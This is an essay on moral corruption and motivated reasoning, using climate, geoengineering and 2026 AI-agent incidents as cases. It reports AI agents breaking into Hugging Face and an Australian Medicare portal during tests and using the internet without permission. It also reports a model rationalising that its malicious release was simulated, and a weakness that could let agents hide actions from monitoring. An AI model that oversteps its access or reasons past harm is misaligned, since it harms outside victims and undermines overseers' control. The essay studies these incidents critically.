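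Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins was the more comfortable one. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to do what its makers intend). It listed how they differed from OpenAI's case and expressed "cautious optimism". A month later it added two alignment problems to the operational one. Its models had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and they had engaged in what the company calls motivated reasoning. One model worked out that publishing its malicious software would be a real attack if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic published this less flattering account on its own initiative, and a complacent company would have had little reason to do so.

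### The delay in telling Australia

There is too little public information about OpenAI's staff in June to tell whether they were complacent when the agent entered the Medicare portal. Three weeks earlier, some of their colleagues had seen other agents using the internet without permission, but nothing published connects the two events.

More is known about what happened after OpenAI found out. It learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its records because of the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company emailed a publicly listed address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

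Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said, "Our response here was not good enough." Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as explaining that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also thought staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

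Someone who sees an intrusion into a government's health portal as a technical matter may well feel that it can wait, which is complacency. Wanting more facts may instead be ordinary care, or it may be unreasonable doubt, if the company requires more certainty before delivering unwelcome news than it would elsewhere. The facts Australia needed first would have fitted into two sentences, and Australia could have begun its own inquiries while OpenAI established the rest.

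OpenAI had moved much faster in July. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating, whereas nobody in Canberra was asking about the Medicare portal.

That comparison is also evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI hoped to keep the breach quiet. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Among so many incidents, a breach that exposed some non-sensitive statistics may have looked minor, and it can be reasonable to rank incidents by seriousness. But a government is better placed than OpenAI to judge how serious an intrusion into its own systems is.

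The Australian authorities were also slow. Several days passed before the email reached the country's cybersecurity centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

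### Do the pauses show that nobody was complacent?

Both companies reacted strongly once they knew what had happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and moved staff to security and alignment. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

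OpenAI also changed its rule for the most severe alerts. On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company also delayed the release of a new model over safety concerns, days after Australia disclosed the Medicare breach, according to Știrile ProTV.

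These measures were expensive, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. They are much weaker evidence about attitudes in the months before, because bad news alarms both complacent people and people whose earlier confidence was reasonable. OpenAI's pauses count against delusion, which would have survived the news, but we would expect them whether or not the company had been complacent in June. Anthropic's work in April is better evidence against complacency, because the company began it before it knew of any break-in.

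Opinions differ on how long the concern will last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's summer pause a positive sign. She described pacing AI development as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her comments, says there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time. It also lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, though they may have left for unrelated reasons.

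OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that attacks its own defences is looking for bad news, which complacent people avoid. It is less clear whether its new confidence is justified. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

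It matters a great deal if companies become careful only after harm, because they can learn from small accidents only if those come before a large one. The town below the dam can't learn this way, because its first accident is the flood. In the 2026 incidents the harm was limited, and the companies learned of it within months. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Cotra thinks it might be the last one we get.

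### Australia's response

Until now, companies have largely decided for themselves whether to tell anyone what their agents have done. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including compulsory reporting, and promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties. His government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

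The review also proposed considering a new criminal offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused. A court would have to ask what the company had been warned of, what a precaution would have cost, and why the company thought it was safe, which are much the same questions anyone looking for complacency would ask.

Compulsory reporting would resolve the unclear responsibility that Kaas describes, at least for one decision. An employee who finds a breach would no longer have to wonder whether telling the victim can wait, or whose job it is. OpenAI has already become faster at reporting without a law. It told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, and Kwon attributed the speed to monitoring its models in real time during training. A duty to report would not have helped Medicare between June and August, when neither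 OpenAI nor the Australian government knew there was anything to report.

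## What the cases share and how to tell corruption from honest disagreement

People who allege moral corruption claim that someone reasoned badly because he wanted the conclusion. In the seven cases, critics usually have better evidence of the bad reasoning than of the motive.

| Case | Main mechanism alleged | Who gains | Whom it misleads | Strength of the evidence | Best innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
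| John Dashwood | Selective attention, ending in delusion and hypocrisy | John, Fanny and their son | John himself | Very strong, because Austen reports his thoughts | A vague promise leaves room for judgment |
| Climate economics and geoengineering | Selective attention | People alive now | Governments, voters and some experts | Fair for governments, weak for experts | The models were simple and already familiar |
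| Exxon and Mobil | Unreasonable doubt and false witness | Oil companies, and drivers for a while | Newspaper readers | Strong for a few statements, weaker on what executives believed | Doubt was sensible at first, and some executives may have kept it sincerely |
| Experiments | Distraction, by choosing not to know | The participant | Mainly the participant | Strong that it happens, but the effect is modest | Inattention, or dislike of a hard choice |
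| Extinction and present harms of AI | Distraction | AI companies, on the critics' account | Voters and legislators | Weak | The danger may deserve the attention |
| AI safety promises | Hypocrisy | AI companies | The public | Mixed | A company that stops alone may achieve nothing |
| AI incidents of 2026 | Complacency | Companies that saved time and money | Their own staff | Fair for OpenAI, weak for Anthropic | Nobody put the separate warnings together |

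In most of these cases, the people who stand to lose cannot check the reasoning of those who stand to gain. The Dashwood women are not in the room, later generations do not exist yet, and newspaper readers had not seen Mobil's files. The dispute about extinction and present harms is an exception, because the people AI already harms and the researchers who take up their cause can answer back. That may partly explain why the evidence of corruption is so weak there.

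The excuses also tend to contain some truth. Climate science was uncertain in 1982, and a company that pauses alone might hand the lead to a careless rival. So showing that an argument is partly true does not clear the person who uses it of corruption.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on who kept records and who released them. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their failures in 2026, while much less is known about Meta's. Ranking the three companies by the amount of embarrassing material available would favor those that disclosed less.

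### What outsiders can document

False witness is the easiest mechanism to document, since the only evidence needed is a statement and proof of what the speaker knew or should have known. Both exist for Mobil, which helped write a primer that described the contrarians' arguments as unconvincing and then repeated their doubts in a newspaper. Outsiders can also document some hypocrisy, because a company's promises and the credit it claims for them are public, but they often can't tell whether the promises guided its decisions.

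Delusion, selective attention and complacency are much harder to establish, because honest people can behave the same way. A deluded executive may give the same speech as one who is honestly mistaken. A councillor may leave the flood map out of a discussion because it is unwelcome or because he has never seen it.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats motivated reasoning as a matter of likelihood, which is easier to detect in a group than in one person. If 60 out of 100 oil executives doubt climate science, compared with 20 out of 100 similar people who have no stake in oil, something about the industry probably explains about 40 of the 60 doubters, but nobody can tell which 40. The executives may not have changed their minds to suit their employers, because the industry may attract people who already had doubts.

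Disagreement between whole groups can also have an innocent explanation. Druckman and McGrath argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that the evidence cited for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people who want accurate beliefs but disagree about which sources are credible. Suppose two councillors each think there is an even chance that the dam is failing. One believes the engineer is right nine times out of ten, so her warning raises his estimate to 90 per cent. The other thinks she is no more reliable than a coin toss, so his estimate stays at 50 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about her. A critic has to find out why the second councillor distrusts her, and whether he would still distrust her if she had said the dam was sound.

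The philosopher Ian James Kidd calls accusing people of such faults "vice-charging". Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, explains Kidd's distinction between robust charges and rhetorical ones, which the accuser cannot spell out when asked. The following tests are ways to spell out a charge of corruption, though none is conclusive.

### Unequal standards of proof

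One test is to compare how much proof people demand for unwelcome claims and for welcome ones, though a difference can be reasonable. Suppose a councillor has good grounds for being 95 per cent sure that the dam is sound, and a type of survey is right 80 per cent of the time. If the survey indicates that the dam is sound, the chance that it is wrong is about 1 per cent. If it indicates that the dam is failing, the chance is about 83 per cent. She should therefore question the bad news more than the good news, even if she has nothing to gain from either.

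This matters for a common type of experiment on political bias. Researchers describe the same method to everyone, but tell some people that it led to a conclusion their party likes and others that it led to one their party dislikes. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that these experiments often cannot show that political motives caused the groups to respond differently, because people in both groups may just be comparing the result with what they already believed.

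In its 1997 advertisement, Mobil doubted the climate science but not the factory closures. The advertisement does badly on this test even with that allowance, because the company's existing beliefs cannot explain its doubt about the science, given its primer's comments on the contrarians two years earlier.

In the dispute about AI, both camps can apply a double standard to evidence. Some people reject machine-learning researchers' estimates of extinction risk as guesswork, but believe without any measurement that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias. Others rely on the estimates, but want a controlled experiment before they believe that such talk distracts anyone. Each group could defend its double standard by citing evidence it already had, but it would have to say what that evidence was.

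### Private and public statements

A gap between what people say in private and in public suggests that they do not believe one of the two, but it can also have honest reasons. Members of Sarewitz's geoengineering panel, for example, traded concessions, as readers of a joint report should expect. Gardiner raises the more troubling possibility that some experts endorse emission cuts and strong governance in print because they expect only a modest research programme to follow, though he allows that this may not be true of many scientists. One could check by asking panel members separately which recommendations they would give up last.

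Anthropic's pledge to pause was unusual in that the published policy contained the escape clause, while employees reportedly made a firmer promise in conversation. Anyone who read the policy carefully could have found the exception, which makes deliberate concealment less likely.

Someone who says the same thing in private and in public is probably not lying, but they may still be deluded, since a deluded person believes what they say.

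### Judgments that change with incentives

If people's beliefs follow their interests, changing the interests should change the beliefs. Experiments give the cleanest evidence because researchers can assign the interests at random. Babcock and colleagues' negotiation experiment supports the charge of corruption, since students' views of a fair settlement depended on their side. Stötzer and Zimmermann's study counts against it, because the chance to keep $20 did not make people doubt climate science.

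Outside the laboratory, incentives and evidence often change together. By the time Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic had more to gain from a slowdown, but the evidence of danger had also grown. Either could explain his change of mind. It would be easier to tell which did if Anthropic fell behind. Commercial interest would hardly explain his concern if he then wanted a slowdown that left a rival in front, but it would be a much more plausible explanation if he lost interest in a slowdown while the danger stayed the same.

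### Better options dropped without a reason

This test starts with the reason someone gives for a choice. A critic looks for another option that the same reason supports more strongly, then asks why the person rejected it. The person's objection to that option does not count if it applies equally to the one they chose.

John Dashwood fails this test because he never goes back to the single payment he had been planning for days, even though it would have met his objections to the annuity.

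OpenAI's case is less clear. Its reason for switching off other safeguards during the tests did not apply to monitors that only watch, but their cost might have been reason enough to do without them. Leaving them out was a misjudgment if someone at OpenAI compared that cost with the danger beforehand and got it wrong, but complacency is more likely if nobody thought the comparison worth making.

### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

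Someone who honestly doubts a risk can usually say what evidence would convince them. The council that asks for a third survey of the dam should be able to say what finding would make it start the repair. If it can't, more surveys probably won't lead it to act.

Exxon came close to doing this when its 1982 briefing gave 1995 as the earliest likely date for detecting warming. The briefing did not commit the company to changing its mind. Even so, an executive who took his own scientists' forecast seriously should have become less doubtful when it came true, but Raymond was still expressing doubt in 2002.

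Anthropic said in advance what would make it pause, but it withdrew the rule as the condition came within reach. Karnofsky complained of pressure to find that no model had met the condition, which suggests that someone with nothing to lose from a pause should make that judgment. People may have good reasons to revise their criteria, but a revision is more credible if they make it well before the criteria are close to being met.

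### A bad motive does not make a claim false

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. If the engineer's brother sells concrete, she has a motive for recommending a repair, but the dam may still be failing. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that the story of a hostile superintelligence has little to do with scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". That might explain why the story spread, but it doesn't show whether such a system would be dangerous.

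*Geoengineering and Moral Schizophrenia*, a later paper by Gardiner, distinguishes two questions. The justificatory question is under what future conditions geoengineering might be justified, including who would govern it and how victims would be compensated. The contextual question is about the ethical setting of the current push for geoengineering, and it includes moral corruption. If a critic shows that a government favours geoengineering because it postpones emission cuts, that is a reason for suspicion, but the critic still has to examine the case for geoengineering.

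Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Fanny Dashwood's wish to keep the money doesn't matter when judging her sums about the annuity, because anyone can check them. But when an AI company claims to have secured its test environment, outsiders can't easily check, so the company's interest in being believed is a reason to ask for an independent inspection. Once inspectors have reported, that interest matters much less.

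### Both sides can make the charge

In an article for Biola University, Kidd describes how the two sides of the climate debate accuse each other of the same faults. A British environment minister called deniers dogmatic. The American senator James Inhofe replied that the arrogant people were the scientists who claimed to predict the climate far ahead.

Raising the alarm can be self-serving, since warnings can bring grants to a scientist, donations to a charity and publicity to a company. *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, sorts the interests in the geoengineering debate into fortune, fear, fame and fanaticism, and finds them among both promoters and opponents. It recommends expecting people to be honest but planning for those who are not.

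In AI, too, the same conclusion can serve very different interests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change may deserve relatively more attention. An AI company that dislikes regulation would welcome that conclusion, and so would a malaria charity that competes with AI safety for donations. If convenience alone were evidence of corruption, both would be guilty, and so would the safety researchers who disagree with them. Tests like the ones above help distinguish corruption from honest disagreement.

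Definitions can also favour one side. Kidd warns that if critics define dogmatism as irrational resistance to the authority of science, climate sceptics will reject the charge because they dispute that authority. He wants critics to define a fault in terms that both sides accept and to say exactly whom they are accusing.

Supran and Oreskes's study of Exxon is partly open to this objection, because an executive who distrusted the IPCC could refuse to be judged by its reports, though he could less easily reject his own company's documents. A double standard is good evidence of corruption for the same reason, since the critic judges people only by a standard they already use.

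In *Charging Others With Epistemic Vice* (2016), Kidd says that a charge of epistemic vice works only if critic and target agree to some extent, and that they are least likely to agree in the situations that most provoke such charges. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants the target to confess. It matters less for Gardiner's purpose of protecting public discussion, because voters can see that Mobil contradicted itself whether or not Mobil admits it.

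People who make these charges should make them consistently. Moral hazard means having less reason to avoid a risk because something protects you from its consequences, and Gernot Wagner complains in *Geoengineering* that people usually misuse the term. Seat belts may lead some people to drive faster, yet hardly anyone calls them an excuse for bad driving. People who oppose geoengineering because it might weaken efforts to cut emissions should be able to explain why they don't oppose sea walls, which might do the same.

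### Does the charge drive people away?

Preston worries that talk of moral corruption has a "political cost" because researchers who sincerely want to help become defensive when someone suggests that they only want to avoid cutting emissions. According to Gardiner, Preston thinks we should heed the warning about corruption but not let it drive the discussion.

Gardiner calls this worry a "chilling effect" and answers that researchers' intentions are not his subject. He also thinks a different fear does more to keep good scientists away. Many of those he has met are afraid their work will make environmental injustice worse and make them complicit in it. Talking openly about corruption puts this fear into words. He thinks it is more dangerous to encourage research by assuming that governments would use it only with compensation and a safe exit, which he calls a "warming effect".

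In a note, Gardiner separates two losses that Preston might have in mind. Ethicists might lose chances to work with scientists, though he says he has seen no sign of this, or scientists might abandon geoengineering, including the responsible kind. Some might accept the second loss if they thought responsible geoengineering unlikely and the irresponsible kind very dangerous, and he does not find either view obviously wrong. He adds that refusing to take part for fear of the accusation does not protect anyone from corruption, and that people who want to stay out could conveniently blame his argument.

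This reply is persuasive about whether to discuss corruption, but less persuasive about how to discuss it. Scientists who avoid ethicists are unlikely to tell Gardiner, so his not having seen any is weak evidence that there are none. A researcher who reads that her field is prone to moral corruption may also not notice that the charge is aimed at governments. It would be fairer to name a specific decision, such as a ministry's choice to fund research while rejecting emission cuts, than to call a field or profession prone to corruption.

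Sceptics can also feel pressure to keep quiet. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes policy meetings where people who doubt what AI can do apologise for sounding like sceptics, and argues that this makes it harder to criticise unsupported claims. If others then call this doubt a symptom of complacency, the next doubter may say nothing, and the meeting will miss an objection that might have been right.

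Accusations may also discourage disclosure. Much of the case against OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own reports. If a company is open about risks and is only accused of complacency in return, its rivals will learn to publish less. Critics can reduce this risk by giving credit for disclosure, and a legal duty to report would make disclosure depend less on how companies respond to criticism.

### Can anything count against the charge?

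A theory of corruption becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters treat every denial as another symptom. For example, if the council says it has honest doubts about the survey and a critic replies that corrupt people always say that, nothing the council says can count against the accusation.

Gardiner sometimes comes close to this. He and Jamieson disagree about how people see their own emissions. Jamieson thinks most people see them as similar to a case where many people get on with their lives and, as a result, future people in other countries have no bicycles. That hardly feels like wrongdoing. Gardiner thinks people are more likely to compare them to throwing fireworks over the poor part of town. Both agree that this is an empirical question, but Gardiner adds that if people did prefer the bicycle comparison, "this may itself be a sign of moral corruption". Either answer would then be compatible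 with his view. He does say that we would need to know why people see it that way, and a survey might find an innocent reason, such as never having heard that emissions can kill. To make the theory testable, he would have to accept such a finding as evidence against it.

Specific charges of corruption are easier to refute than the general theory. Stötzer and Zimmermann's experiments did not support the charge that people deny climate change to excuse keeping money. The charge that Anthropic's pledge was hypocritical is weaker because the policy led staff to build protections. A critic can make a charge testable by stating beforehand what evidence would clear the accused. The general claim that the present generation is vulnerable to corruption has no such test, so it is better treated as a reason to examine convenient arguments carefully than as grounds for calling anyone who makes one corrupt.

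### Is AI risk an intergenerational problem?

Gardiner's theory depends on harm coming so long after the benefit that the people who benefit escape it. Carbon dioxide fits well because much of its harm will fall on people not yet born. AI fits less well if the danger is only a decade or so away, because most of the people now deciding about AI would live to see the result. An AI catastrophe in the 2090s would be more like climate change, since a chief executive who is fifty today would almost certainly be dead by then. Whether the theory fits AI therefore depends partly on a forecast, and people may be biased toward a distant date because it is more comfortable to believe.

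Decision-makers have a selfish reason to be careful when a catastrophe could happen soon. DeCanio and Fremstad hoped that governments would act on the climate if they understood the science better, but Gardiner doubted they would. That hope is much more reasonable for an AI catastrophe ten years away, because even a purely selfish government would want to survive.

Selfish reasons may still not be enough, because the gains and the risks fall on different people. Suppose developing AI quickly adds a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, and we measure each person's gain as a percentage of what the rest of their life is worth to them.

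| | Gain from speed | Loss from added risk | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an AI company | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| Anyone else alive | +1 | −5 | −4 |

The owner would accept the gamble and so impose it on billions of people who would refuse it. A few firms take most of the gains, while people who never consented share the risk. This is a serious injustice, but it is between people alive at the same time. The losers can vote, sue, strike or demand a treaty, which the later generations in the Pure Intergenerational Problem cannot do. The incidents of 2026 were a small example of this, since Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences of OpenAI's tests but could investigate and complain.

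Now suppose AI improves medicine so much that everyone else gains 6 instead of 1. Everyone alive would then benefit on balance and might agree to the gamble. Only future people would be left out, and they would face a 5 per cent chance of never existing. This is closer to Gardiner's problem, because the living all gain by imposing a risk on people who cannot object.

But it is unclear whether people who never exist lose anything. Di Paola mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. People who owe their existence to a harmful policy can hardly complain that it made them worse off. Extinction is a stranger case because nobody would be left to complain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that longtermists, who regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority, nevertheless consider the loss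 of all future generations a central reason to prevent extinction. One can accept their view without calling extinction buck-passing, which requires later people to bear the burden.

Some AI dangers short of extinction do fit Gardiner's model. The present generation might come to rely on systems it cannot fully control and leave its successors unable to switch them off safely, just as later generations might be unable to stop geoengineering without risking sudden warming. Short terms of office can also let people pass problems on within one lifetime. A minister who leaves office in two years can leave a problem that is ten years away to his successor, although he will still be alive when it arrives.

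Some excuses are much weaker when the danger is near and threatens everyone. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $100 of damage counts as 76 cents today if it happens in a century, but as $61 if it happens in ten years, so a minister can't use discounting to make a near catastrophe look trivial. People who are in danger themselves also gain less from hypocrisy about future generations, though a company may still want undeserved credit from its customers.

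If the harm would fall on complacent people themselves, they could no longer take comfort in the thought that others will bear it. They might still be complacent, since people also neglect dangers to themselves, as smokers do. They could also still be deluded, because a frightened person may want to believe that he is safe. Gardiner's theory would not explain complacency or delusion of this kind, because the motive would not be to exploit later people without admitting it.

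False witness, pandering and unreasonable doubt depend least on the delay. A company with a product to sell can profit from all three while its customers are still alive, as the tobacco companies did. It can also profit from distraction and selective attention when regulators are considering a costly rule. These mechanisms can work whenever one group gains and another loses, and AI can lead to both within a few years.
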